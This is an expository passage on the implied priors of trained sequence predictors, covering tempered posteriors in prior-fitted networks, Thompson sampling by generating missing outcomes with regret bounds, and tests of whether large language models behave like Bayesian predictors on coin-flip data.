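To test this, they trained networks on small sets of candidate priors for which the exact posterior is easy to compute. They compared the networks' outputs on longer datasets with posteriors tempered by a range of powers. The outputs most closely matched the posterior with a power of about $n/n_{\text{test}}$. In theory, the extra error on long datasets stays at around $1/n$ instead of falling to $1/n_{\text{test}}$, and in their experiments the improvement did level off.

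Suppose a network of this type learns Laplace's rule on 100 coin flips and then sees 10,000 flips with 2,000 heads. It treats them as 20 heads in 100 and predicts 21/102, or 0.206, where the full posterior would give 0.200. With more flips, the random error in the proportion of heads keeps shrinking, but the bias of 0.006 remains. Nagler saw the same pattern in TabPFN, and had warned that a PFN need not behave like any Bayesian predictor on datasets larger than those it was trained on. For the networks Cannella and colleagues studied, the tempered posterior describes the behavior at these larger sizes well.

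Tempering would even help with Huszár's fair coin. After 10,000 fair flips, one side typically leads by about 80. A network trained on sequences of 100 flips from the two biased coins would divide that lead by 100. The odds between the two coins would then be $2^{0.8}$, and the network would predict the leading side with probability 0.545, whereas the exact predictor gives 0.667. If the coin really had a bias of 2/3, the lead would be about 3,333, and the tempered odds would still be about $2^{33}$ in favour of the correct coin. This is a hand calculation for an idealised network, and nobody appears to have run the experiment.

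### More training or a different prior

Errors on inputs longer than those seen in training occur because the predictor doesn't match the prior that generated its training data. Training on longer sequences or larger tables should reduce these errors, and changing the architecture can too, as with Nagler's restriction to nearby rows.

A small change to the prior will help with the fair coin, though more training on the same simulator won't. Suppose the simulator picks a fair coin 1% of the time. The exact predictor's total excess loss on fair coins is then at most $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats, however long the sequence. On the biased coins, the change adds at most 0.01 nats of loss per sequence. Balanced sequences also appear regularly in training, so the loss now constrains the network's predictions after them.

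Prompting cannot replace changing the prior, because a prefix of extra flips can only shift the lead of heads over tails. Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025) argue more generally, in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, that prompts may fail when the target task requires behaviour unlike that of any task in the prior. Reversing Huszár's set-up, they trained networks on coins with uniformly distributed biases and tried to adapt them to a mixture of coins with biases 0.2 and 0.8. Even optimised prefixes of arbitrary numerical vectors could not produce the optimal predictor. Fine-tuning the weights on data from the new mixture, which in effect replaces the generating prior, could produce it.

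Perfect training doesn't remove confounding bias either, because the exact posterior is itself biased. Avoiding this bias requires either a simulator in which the same variables often affect both treatment and outcome, or a correction afterwards.

Changing the simulator can make a large difference, as an older example shows. In *Using Synthetic Data to Train Neural Networks is Model-Based Reasoning*, Le, Baydin and colleagues (2017) trained networks to read Captchas, the distorted words that websites use to block automated visitors. Networks that read over 90% of the synthetic images in the Wikipedia and Facebook styles read almost none of the 500 real ones from each site. Moving the letters of synthetic Wikipedia images by one pixel cut accuracy from 93.6% to 65.2%. Le and colleagues then added random elastic distortions to the simulator, so that it covered more variation than the real images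 contained. Accuracy on real images rose to 81% for Wikipedia and 42% for Facebook.

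## Choosing actions by generating missing outcomes: what a mismatch costs a decision-maker

In the examples so far, a predictor's errors had no effect on which data it saw next. A predictor that chooses actions determines what it observes, so if its prior is wrong, it may never collect the data that would correct the error.

The simplest version of this problem is the multi-armed bandit. In each of $T$ rounds, an agent picks one of $K$ actions and sees the reward for that action only. For example, a news site shows each visitor one of ten new articles and learns whether the visitor clicks. The site may miss a better article that started badly if it always shows the one with the best record so far, but testing all ten equally shows many visitors poor articles. Regret is how much less reward the agent earns per round, on average, than it would by always taking the single best action.

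Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, handles this trade-off with random draws from the posterior. The agent draws one plausible success rate for each action, takes the action with the highest draw, updates the posterior on the result and repeats. The probability that it takes an action is equal to the posterior probability that the action is best. An action with few trials has a wide posterior and sometimes gets the highest draw, so the agent keeps trying it until more data make it unlikely to be the best.

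### Generating the outcomes nobody has seen

In *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (earlier titled *Posterior Sampling via Autoregressive Generation*), Cai, Namkoong and colleagues (2024) replace the posterior draw with rollouts. The outcomes form a table with a row for each action and a column for each round, and the agent has seen one entry per past round. A sequence predictor fills in the rest of each row one outcome at a time, conditioning on the earlier outcomes in that row, both real and generated. The agent averages each row, takes the action with the highest average, and discards the generated entries. If the predictor matches the distribution of tasks exactly, this procedure is Thompson sampling.

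The table has only $T$ columns, so the averages exist even if the predictor's outcomes would not settle in an infinite rollout. The method can therefore use a predictor that has no implied prior.

Suppose the predictor is Laplace's rule, and action A has succeeded in 6 of 8 tries and action B in 1 of 2. The predicted success probabilities are 0.7 for A and 0.5 for B. B has so few tries that some of its rollouts end with averages above 0.8 and others below 0.2. If the rollouts are long, B's average exceeds A's with probability 13/55, so the agent tries B about 24% of the time.

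The table compares this with two simpler ways to use the same predictor. The figures are hand calculations, and ties between the two actions are broken at random.

| How the agent chooses | Chance of B when A has 6 of 8 and B has 1 of 2 | Chance of B when A has 70 of 100 and B has 50 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Generates a long sequence for each action and compares averages | 24% | 0.2% |
| Generates one outcome for each action and compares them | 40% | 40% |
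| Averages 500 separate draws of the next outcome for each action | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |

An agent that generates one outcome per action never stops exploring. If the true rates are 0.7 and 0.5, it loses 0.08 per round on average, however much data it has. An agent that averages separate draws hardly explores, because the average is always close to the prediction, so if B's true rate is 0.9, it may never find out.

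Cai and colleagues observed both failures when they ran all three methods with the same trained network. They note that several earlier papers recommended generating a single outcome but tested it on problems where rewards had almost no noise.

### Why the outcomes must come in sequence

Mittal, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling*, explain the difference with two coins. One is fair, and the other is either two-headed or two-tailed. Both have probability 1/2 of heads on the first flip, so a single prediction can't distinguish them. Suppose a player has ten flips and wants as many heads as possible. If the player flips the unknown coin first, then stays with it after a head or switches to the fair coin after a tail, they get 7.25 heads on average. If they flip only the fair coin, they get 5 on average.

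Uncertainty about the latent task is called epistemic, and more data can reduce it. The remaining randomness, such as the result of a fair flip, is called aleatoric, and more data can't reduce it. Suppose an action's mean reward has posterior variance $\sigma^2$ and each reward adds independent noise of variance $\tau^2$. Then the average of $m$ generated rewards has variance

$$\sigma^2+\frac{\tau^2}{m}\ \text{ in sequence},\qquad \frac{\sigma^2+\tau^2}{m}\ \text{ as separate draws}.$$

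Generating outcomes in sequence preserves epistemic uncertainty because all the outcomes share one latent task, whereas separate draws each come from a different task, so averaging them removes most of that uncertainty. For action B, with 1 success in 2 trials, the average of 500 outcomes has a standard deviation of 0.22 when the predictor generates them in sequence and 0.02 when it draws them separately.

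The same distinction matters in Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding the best setting for an experiment that is slow or expensive to run. A predictor estimates the result at each untested setting, and a search rule picks the next one to try, favouring settings with a high estimate or high uncertainty. Fortini and colleagues point out that existing methods based on TabPFN use the total predictive variance in the search rule, so they test noisy regions too often.

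Suppose two settings both have an estimated result of 10. The experimenter has tested one 20 times, with noise variance 9, so its mean has a variance of 9/20 = 0.45. The other has noise variance 1, but its mean has a variance of 2. The search rule ranks settings by the estimate plus two standard deviations.

| Setting | Score from total variance | Score from epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy, well tested | 16.1 | 11.3 |
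| Quiet, poorly understood | 13.5 | 12.8 |

With total variance, the rule returns to the noisy setting, which would still score 16.0 after 2,000 tests. With epistemic variance, it tries the other setting, where a test would be more informative. Fortini and colleagues propose using their estimate of posterior variance, which is computed from past prediction updates. One concern is that this estimate was low for TabPFN far from the data, where exploration is most needed.

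### A regret bound from the excess log loss

Cai and colleagues show that a small excess log loss guarantees low regret. Let $L$ be the total excess log loss over one action's $T$ outcomes. With rewards between 0 and 1, the regret per round is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{K\ln K}{2T}}+\sqrt{\frac{K\,L}{2}}.$$

The first term is the known bound for exact Thompson sampling and shrinks as the number of rounds grows. The second is the penalty for an imperfect predictor.

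The bound requires that outcomes be independent across actions and that each action's true outcomes be exchangeable over time, though the predictor itself doesn't have to be exchangeable. The bound also averages over tasks from the same distribution that determines $L$, so if future tasks differ from those in the training data, the loss on old data no longer controls the regret.

The proof treats the predictor as a simulator. If the predictor had generated the tasks, filling in the table would be exact posterior sampling, and the first term would bound the regret. For any fixed way of choosing actions, regret is the average of a number between −1 and 1 over possible tables. The distance between the simulated and real distributions over tables limits how much this average differs between them. Pinsker's inequality, used earlier to bound the error in a coin predictor's rollouts, bounds that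 distance in terms of the divergence between the two distributions, which is $K$ times $L$ because the $K$ rows are independent.

Because outcomes are exchangeable, the outcomes that an agent sees for an action, in the order it sees them, have the same distribution as the start of a training sequence. This holds even though the agent's choices determine which outcomes it sees, and even if it tried the action in rounds 3, 17 and 90. This bound therefore has no factor for the shift between training data and the agent's own data, whereas bounds in reinforcement learning usually multiply the prediction error by such a factor.

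### Where the bound is weak

For ten actions and 450 rounds, the first term is 0.16. When $L$ is only 0.2 nats, or 0.0004 nats per outcome, the penalty reaches 1 and makes the bound useless.

Suppose every action's success rate is drawn from a uniform prior. The Krichevsky–Trofimov rule has a genuine but slightly wrong prior, and its excess of about 0.14 nats gives a penalty of 0.84. Laplace's rule shrunk 1% toward one half has no useful implied prior, but its excess of at most 0.044 nats gives a smaller penalty of 0.47. Both rules would probably choose actions nearly as well as Laplace's rule itself, so the guarantee is very pessimistic here.

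The penalty also doesn't shrink with more rounds. If the predictor differs from the truth only in its prior, $L$ can't exceed the divergence between the two priors, so the penalty levels off. If the excess per outcome stays constant instead, the penalty grows as $\sqrt T$.

Cai and colleagues give an example in which a wrong prior causes a lasting loss. A safe action succeeds half the time. A risky action has a success rate of either 3/4 or 1/4, with equal probability, but the predictor's prior gives the higher rate a probability of only $1/T^2$, where $T$ is the number of rounds. With one action of each kind and 500 rounds, the agent has at most a 0.2% chance of ever trying the risky action. In half of cases the risky action is better by 0.25 per round, so the average regret per round stays near 0.125.

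An observer who saw the risky action's outcomes would soon abandon this prior. If the true rate is 3/4, each success triples the odds in favour of that rate and each failure divides them by three, so about 24 outcomes would typically be enough to overcome prior odds of 250,000 to 1 against it. The agent never sees these outcomes because its prior leads it to avoid the action.

When the prior is right, ignoring unpromising actions is very useful. Under exact Thompson sampling, an action with a prior probability below $1/T$ of being best gets less than one trial on average. Suppose a site has 1,000 articles and 10,000 visitors, and based on the headlines, only 20 articles have a probability above $1/10{,}000$ of being best. Using a version of the bound that accounts for this screening lowers it from 0.59 to 0.18.

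### News recommendation

Cai and colleagues tested the method on about 11,000 articles from the Microsoft News Dataset, with clicks as rewards. The predictor used DistilBERT, a small language model, to read each headline, and combined its output with the article's click record. For each of 500 simulated tasks, they drew ten articles not used for training. At every decision, the predictor generated 500 outcomes per article, or 2.5 million over the 500 rounds of a task.

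The versions that read headlines had the lowest regret, but Cai and colleagues describe the gain over ordinary Thompson sampling with a uniform prior as modest. They suggest that this dataset understates the value of text. The choice between the two priors may matter less here because a uniform prior never rules an article out in advance, and clicks soon correct it.

The uncertainty estimates improved more clearly. The researchers built intervals for the click rates of 2,280 new articles, using only the information available before any clicks. The intervals from generated outcomes contained the true rate as often as intended, while those from an ensemble of 50 networks had extremely poor coverage. Their explanation is that the networks in an ensemble differ in their estimates of the average click rate for articles with a given headline, whereas the site needs an estimate of how far a particular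 article's rate might be from that average.

In a simulated problem where the true prior was a mixture of two Beta distributions, a flexible network had nearly the same regret as Thompson sampling with that prior. Networks restricted to a single Beta distribution had worse coverage, even after training, because no single Beta could match the mixture.

*Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to recommendations that depend on the visitor. The agent generates future visitors as well as the missing outcomes, fits a rule that assigns an action to each type of visitor, and applies that rule to the current visitor. The designer chooses how to fit the rule and can add constraints such as a budget or a fairness requirement.

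Their regret bound replaces $\ln K$ with the entropy of the best rule's choices for the $T$ visitors, which measures how uncertain those choices are before any outcomes arrive. The penalty is twice as large as before for the same excess loss. The bound holds only if the agent knows the distribution of visitors and past outcomes don't affect who arrives next.

In tests with ten actions and 500 rounds, averaged over 500 tasks, the method had lower regret than three alternatives that used the same predictor without generating sequences. It also did better than two standard linear methods. Predictors with lower log loss led to lower regret, as one would expect from the bound, although the bound doesn't guarantee that ordering.

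### Which architectures help

Ye and Namkoong compared several ways of making a transformer treat its data as exchangeable, using linear regression tasks with a known posterior. Two were shuffling the training examples and penalising the network when its predictions for the next observation and the one after it disagreed. The most successful was a transformer without position labels that read each input and its response as a single token and restricted which tokens could affect each prediction. With 0.2 million weights, it produced far more accurate posterior samples than a version of GPT-2 with 9 million. Removing the position labels from GPT-2 also helped considerably.

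Longer training sequences improved the posterior too. With eight-dimensional inputs, the divergence between the sampled and exact posteriors fell from 6.2 nats after training on sequences of 8 observations to 0.19 nats after training on sequences of 128.

Mittal and colleagues later showed that restricting attention in specialised ways can stop the order of past observations from affecting a network's predictions without making the network exchangeable. The shrunk coin rule has the same defect. In their controlled tests, networks with these restrictions needed more computation and performed worse than ordinary transformers, in which each position can use everything before it. Because the regret bounds depend on the predictor only through its log loss, a designer can compare architectures by their loss on complete sequences from held-out tasks, without first showing that any of them is exchangeable.

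## Large language models: looking for a prior when the generating prior is unknown

Large language models also learn by minimising log loss, but the latent tasks behind their training text were not drawn from a stated prior. Researchers therefore have no known distribution to compare with a histogram of the models' rollouts, and they can't compute the models' excess log loss. When the coin network's rollouts departed from the uniform distribution, the error was in the network, but an odd result from a language model could come from the text, the network or the sampling method.

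There is also no neutral prompt for making a language model generate coin flips. The coin network began each rollout from a start token that carried no information, but a language model has to be given some text about a coin, and that text influences its predictions. Any prior sampled this way is therefore conditional on the wording of the prompt.

### A latent concept behind each document

The view that language models infer a latent task from the prompt goes back to *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021). The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits this group as the first to interpret in-context learning as Bayesian inference. Xie and colleagues asked why a model trained only to continue documents can pick up a task from examples. For example, GPT-3 ranks "Polish" first when given a few famous names, each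 followed by the person's nationality, and then Marie Curie's name.

In their theory, each document has a latent concept, such as the usual order of facts in a biography. The concept comes from a prior and sets the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model, which generates the text. To continue a document well, a predictor has to infer its concept. The same inference works on a prompt:

$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt})=\int p(\text{output}\mid\text{concept},\text{prompt})\;p(\text{concept}\mid\text{prompt})\;d(\text{concept}).$$

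As examples accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the concept they share.

A biography goes from name to nationality to occupation, while the prompt jumps from one person's nationality to another person's name. Such jumps are improbable in normal documents, so they could count as evidence for the wrong concept. Xie and colleagues prove that the top prediction still becomes optimal if each example gives more evidence for the right concept than the jumps can give against it. If each example gives 2 nats and a jump takes away at most 1.5, the odds of the right concept grow by a factor of at least 1.6 per example. If each example gives only 1 nat, the theorem doesn't apply.

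The proof assumes that the model fits its training distribution exactly, so its predictions cannot differ from those implied by the generating prior. It also assumes that the prior includes the prompt's concept, that under this concept any hidden state can follow any other, and that separators such as line breaks are not much more likely under one concept than another.

Transformers and LSTMs trained on a small synthetic dataset of this kind learned from examples in their prompts. Larger networks did this better than smaller ones, even when their training loss on documents was the same. These results show that in-context learning can arise from a prior over concepts. They don't show whether ordinary text has this structure, or what prior a particular language model has.

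### Tests that need no known prior

Falck and colleagues looked for a test that works for any prior. Any Bayesian predictor for exchangeable data has the martingale property, so they gave language models some data, had them generate more, and checked two consequences of that property. The average generated value should be the same at every position in the rollout, and a generated value should be as strongly related to a distant later value as to the next one. They compared both statistics with the range that a reference Bayesian model produced in the same procedure.

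| Data | Observed | Generated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips, bias 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 | 50 | 25 | Mostly within the range, except GPT-4 at 0.3 and 0.5 |
| The same coin flips | 50 | 100 | More frequent departures |
| Gaussian numbers, mean −1, variance 1 | 100 | 50 | Clear departures in every model except GPT-3.5 |
| Patients described in words, with or without a symptom and a disease | 80 | 40 | Departures in both models tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |

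The models were Llama 2 and Mistral (7 billion parameters each), GPT-3 in two sizes, GPT-3.5, and GPT-4. All date from 2023 or earlier, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

Falck and colleagues had expected trouble with long rollouts. If a model has a 0.5% chance at each step of doing something other than continuing the data, 12% of 25-step rollouts will go wrong, but 39% of 100-step rollouts will. This makes it hard to sample a prior, because longer rollouts are more likely to drift, but after 25 flips the fraction of heads can still differ from its limit with a standard deviation of 0.1. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) tries to repair the generated data by making generation insensitive to order and filtering out continuations that look non-Bayesian.

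A third test measured how uncertainty shrank with more data. Falck and colleagues had each model generate half as many flips of a fair coin as it had observed, then measured the interquartile range of the estimated bias across rollouts. For an exact Bayesian predictor, this range is about 0.16 after 50 flips and 0.08 after 200, by hand calculation. The range shrank too slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had little data. Mistral and the larger GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate.

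However, passing this test is weak evidence, because most of the spread in such short rollouts comes from the randomness of the coin tosses. A model that always gave heads a probability of 1/2 would have a range about 83% as wide as the Bayesian one, and its range would shrink at the same rate.

Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. That is correct for a Bayesian who treats the data as exchangeable, but the theory of Xie and colleagues doesn't require exchangeability, which text lacks. Suppose a predictor gives 99% prior probability to a coin with a uniformly distributed bias and 1% to a list that strictly alternates. After heads-tails-heads-tails-heads-tails, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the alternating list to 41%. The predictor then gives heads a probability of 0.71 on the next flip and 0.29 on the one after. It applies Bayes'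 rule exactly but fails the martingale test because its prior doesn't consist only of coin biases.

### Nearly Bayesian on average

In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) reply to the martingale critique. They accept that reordering exchangeable data changes a language model's predictions, and they ask how much this increases log loss. They prove that the expected excess loss from using one random ordering equals the excess loss of the average prediction across orderings plus a penalty for not averaging. Suppose the correct probability of heads is 0.7, and a model gives 0.6 for one ordering of the data and 0.8 for another. The average is exactly right, so it has no excess loss, but using one of the two orderings at random adds 0.025 nats on average.

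Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters were tested on sequences of the digits 0 and 1. After 256 observations, the excess loss on the next digit was 0.020 bits for the smaller model and 0.011 for the larger. When the predictions were averaged over orderings, their divergence from the Bayesian reference was about 0.002 bits for the smaller model and 0.001 for the larger. These figures were calculated after mixing each prediction with a uniform guess, weighted at 1%, to prevent extreme losses.

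This is good evidence that the models predict coin-like data well, but averaging over orderings doesn't show that they have a prior. Averaging makes the prediction depend only on the counts, and a predictor can have that property without having a useful implied prior, as the coin rule does when its predictions are shrunk 1% toward one half.

The remaining error is also large compared with the difference between priors. Using the Krichevsky–Trofimov prior when the true prior is uniform adds at most 0.145 nats to the total loss, however long the sequence. An excess of 0.020 bits (0.014 nats) per prediction adds up to that much after about ten predictions. The early predictions are more informative. After four observations, the averaged predictions of both models were slightly closer to the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule than to Laplace's, which hints at a prior favouring lopsided coins. By 64 observations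 there was no consistent difference.

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that language models give more weight to recent flips. They showed models 100 flips of a coin whose bias changed from 0.75 to 0.25 halfway through. Ordinary Bayesian updating did not explain the predictions well. Updating fit much better, and in some cases almost perfectly, when the earlier counts of heads and tails were multiplied by a constant $\gamma$ below 1 before each new flip was added.

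If older flips are discounted with $\gamma=0.9$, the rule soon becomes the constant-step average worked out earlier, whose infinite rollouts end in nearly all heads or nearly all tails. A language model that discounted this way could pass a martingale test even though no prior over biases explained its predictions. Discounting may still be sensible in this experiment, because the coin did change.

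Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) reported larger errors in *BayesBench*, which tested seven instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The models saw 100 coin flips, one per turn of a conversation, and predicted the next flip after each. Smaller models' predictions often stayed too close to 1/2, while those of larger models often moved too far toward 0 or 1. Giving the same flips in a single message changed the predictions, most of all for the smaller models.

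Both studies included Qwen 2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, so some of the disagreement probably comes from the prompts. Chlon and colleagues had the models continue a list of digits, while Samanta and colleagues asked them a question. Someone asked to predict a coin that lands heads 75% of the time should answer "heads" every time, so a probability near 1 on "heads" may be a sensible response to the question rather than a bad estimate of the coin's bias. None of these newer studies tested a model released after 2024.

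### Sampling a prior through a chain of guesses

Iterated learning, which psychologists developed for use with people, samples a prior without long rollouts. A learner sees data and guesses the hypothesis behind them. The experimenter then generates new data from that guess, and the next learner sees only the new data. Zhu and Griffiths (2025) put a language model in the learner's place in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*. Each round uses a fresh prompt, and the model's weights never change.

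Griffiths and Kalish showed in 2007 that the guesses settle on the learner's prior if each guess is a random draw from the posterior. Suppose the current hypothesis $h$ already has the prior distribution. Data $d$ generated from it then have the distribution $p(d)$ that the prior implies, and the next guess $h'$ has the distribution

$$\sum_d p(d)\,p(h'\mid d)=p(h').$$

So if the chain's current hypothesis is distributed according to the prior, the next one is too. If the chain can get from any hypothesis to any other, it also converges to the prior from any starting point. Statisticians call this kind of procedure a Gibbs sampler.

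For example, suppose coin A lands heads 3/4 of the time and coin B 1/4 of the time, and the learner's prior probability for A is 0.8. The learner sees one flip per round.

| Step | Starting from A | Starting from B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the flip is heads | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Probability of guessing A after heads | 0.923 | 0.923 |
| Probability of guessing A after tails | 0.571 | 0.571 |
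| Overall probability that the next guess is A | 0.835 | 0.659 |

A chain that starts from B guesses A with probability 0.659 after one round, 0.775 after two and 0.796 after three, approaching 0.8. With more data per round, the chain moves more slowly because each guess stays closer to the last. For a learner with a uniform prior over biases who sees ten flips per round, the average distance from 1/2 shrinks by only a sixth each round, so 11% of it remains after 12 rounds.

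Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 rounds each on a version of GPT-4 from April 2024. In each round of the coin task, they showed the model ten flips and asked how many heads to expect in 100. The guesses moved toward the extremes, and most ended near 0% or 100%. Chains run with people have produced a similar U-shaped distribution.

In another task, the model judged how strongly a protein affects a gene. Zhu and Griffiths used the distribution from the chains as a prior to predict the model's answers to new questions. This usually gave slightly better predictions than a uniform prior. For proteins that promote the effect, the typical error was 0.19, against 0.21 with the uniform prior. For proteins that suppress it, predictions using the chains' prior correlated better with the answers but had a slightly larger error, 0.27 against 0.26.

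For quantities such as male lifespans and cake baking times, the model's most common guesses matched people's, though its guesses often varied less. The method also produced distributions for the dates of future events, with medians of 2042 for superhuman AI, 2045 for zero carbon emissions and 2050 for a Mars colony.

### When the guesses are not posterior samples

The convergence argument fails if the model gives its best estimate instead of a random draw from the posterior. Cui and Yu (2025) worked out one such case in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* Suppose the model repeats the observed frequency, so 3 heads in 10 flips lead to an answer of 30 in 100. The next ten flips then come from a coin with bias 0.3. The number of heads varies from round to round until it reaches 0 or 10, where it stays. The average across chains doesn't change, so chains that start with 3 heads end at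 all heads 30% of the time. The histogram looks like a prior that favors very lopsided coins, although the model has used no prior.

This may explain GPT-4's U shape. Zhu and Griffiths list the coin chains as converged after one round, but also describe a gradual shift toward the extremes. Repeating frequencies would produce both results if the convergence check measured only typical values, because the average stays fixed while the spread grows.

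Cui and Yu propose rerunning the chains from different starting values, since the long-run distribution of a true Gibbs sampler doesn't depend on where it starts. GPT-4o mini failed this test on the coin task because the proportion of its chains ending at all heads followed the starting value, as would be expected if the model repeated the frequencies it was given. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku produced distributions that peaked around 1/2 from every starting value, and Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters favoured low values. GPT-4o's chains always ended near all heads because the model avoided predicting zero heads. On the lifespan task, every model's answers converged to a similar distribution regardless of the starting value.

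A model can pass this test without sampling from its posterior. Suppose it always answers with the posterior mean under a uniform prior, $(h+1)/12$ after $h$ heads in ten flips. By hand calculation, its chain converges from any start to a hump around 1/2 with a standard deviation of 0.215, whereas the uniform prior is flat, with a standard deviation of 0.289. The humps from the two Claude models could therefore reflect a preference for best estimates, a prior favouring fair coins, or both. GPT-4o passed too, and Cui and Yu attribute its result to the procedure.

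The model must also interpret the data as the experimenter does. In the lifespan task, the experimenter picks a man's current age uniformly between 1 and the last predicted lifespan, then asks how long a random man of that age will live. A model might reasonably answer by sampling from the lifespans of all men who reach that age. The chain would then settle on the model's lifespan distribution with each lifespan weighted by its length. If half of men in the model's distribution died at 40 and half at 80, two-thirds of the chain's guesses would be 80.

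### Three probes of the same coin

The simplest probe is to ask the model directly. Gupta and colleagues used 50 wordings of an unfinished sentence about a coin flip and measured the probability of "heads". Every model they tested favoured heads. But the probability of heads on the next flip gives only the mean of the prior over the coin's bias. One can also ask the model to state a whole distribution, but that may not be the prior it uses when making predictions. *AutoElicit* (2024) distinguishes the two, and finds the second by fitting a statistical model to the predictions and examining the fitted parameters.

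The table shows the results three probes would give for hypothetical models simple enough to work out by hand. Each model predicts the next flip and separately answers the question used in iterated learning.

| Model | Heads on the first flip | Fraction of heads in infinite rollouts | Iterated learning, ten flips per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts by Laplace's rule and answers with a posterior draw | 1/2 | Uniform | Uniform |
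| Predicts by Laplace's rule and answers with the posterior mean | 1/2 | Uniform | Hump around 1/2 |
| Gives 1/2 on the first flip, then uses the observed frequency for predictions and answers | 1/2 | 0 or 1, equally likely | 0 or 1, in proportions set by the starting value |

The direct question can't distinguish these three models. Rollouts distinguish the third from the others, and iterated learning distinguishes all three. However, iterated learning doesn't recover the second model's uniform implied prior, because that model's answers aren't posterior draws. For a real language model, agreement between rollouts and iterated learning would be better evidence than either alone, since they depend on different assumptions. Nobody appears to have published results from all three methods for the same model and question.

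### Temperature, tuning and wording

Rollouts sample from the model's distribution only if each token is drawn from its unmodified probabilities. Many systems change these probabilities with a temperature $T$, which raises each one to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. For a coin, this turns odds of 4 to 1 into $4^{1/T}$ to 1, so at $T = 0.8$ a predicted probability of 0.80 becomes 0.85.

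This small change is repeated at every flip, so the rollouts no longer reflect the prior. Under Laplace's rule with any temperature below 1, whichever side leads comes up more often than its share so far, so the fraction of heads in every infinite rollout goes to 0 or 1. With any temperature above 1, it goes to 1/2. Only a temperature of exactly 1 preserves the uniform distribution. Top-p sampling, which drops the least likely tokens, can remove one side completely. With a threshold of 0.95, it removes tails after 19 heads in a row, because Laplace's rule then gives heads a probability of 20/21, and every later flip is heads.

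Renda, Hopkins and Carbin (2023) used such settings in *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?* They asked LLaMA models, the predecessors of Llama 2, for uniform random numbers between 0 and 1. Independent draws from a fixed prompt were closer to uniform than numbers generated in sequence. But they computed the independent draws from the models' exact probabilities and generated the sequences with a temperature of 0.8, a top-p threshold of 0.95 and a repetition penalty, so decoding may account for part of the difference. They also limited each sequence to ten numbers because smaller models' output tended to become repetitive in longer ones.

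Instruction tuning trains a model further on instructions and suitable responses, so the tuned model's probabilities are no longer meant to match those of ordinary text. Renda and colleagues found that Alpaca, a tuned version of the smallest LLaMA model, was further from uniform than the original. Falck and colleagues suggest that tuning may also explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than the larger GPT-3 on long coin rollouts, though those models differ in many other ways.

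Tuning can help when the prompt states a prior. Gupta and colleagues wrote prompts that stated how often a coin landed heads. The stated rate had little effect on untuned models, which mostly gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80%. Tuned models did somewhat better, especially when the stated rate was 0% or 100%. Showing example flips in the prompt worked better than describing the coin. Three examples improved the predictions considerably, but even 100 did not make them fully accurate.

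Averaging over many wordings reduces the influence of any one of them, but the result may not describe the model under any actual prompt. If half the wordings led a model to treat the coin as fair and half led it to expect 90% heads, the average for the first flip would be 70%. The share of heads in rollouts would cluster near 50% for the first half of the wordings and near 90% for the second, with hardly any rollouts close to 70%.
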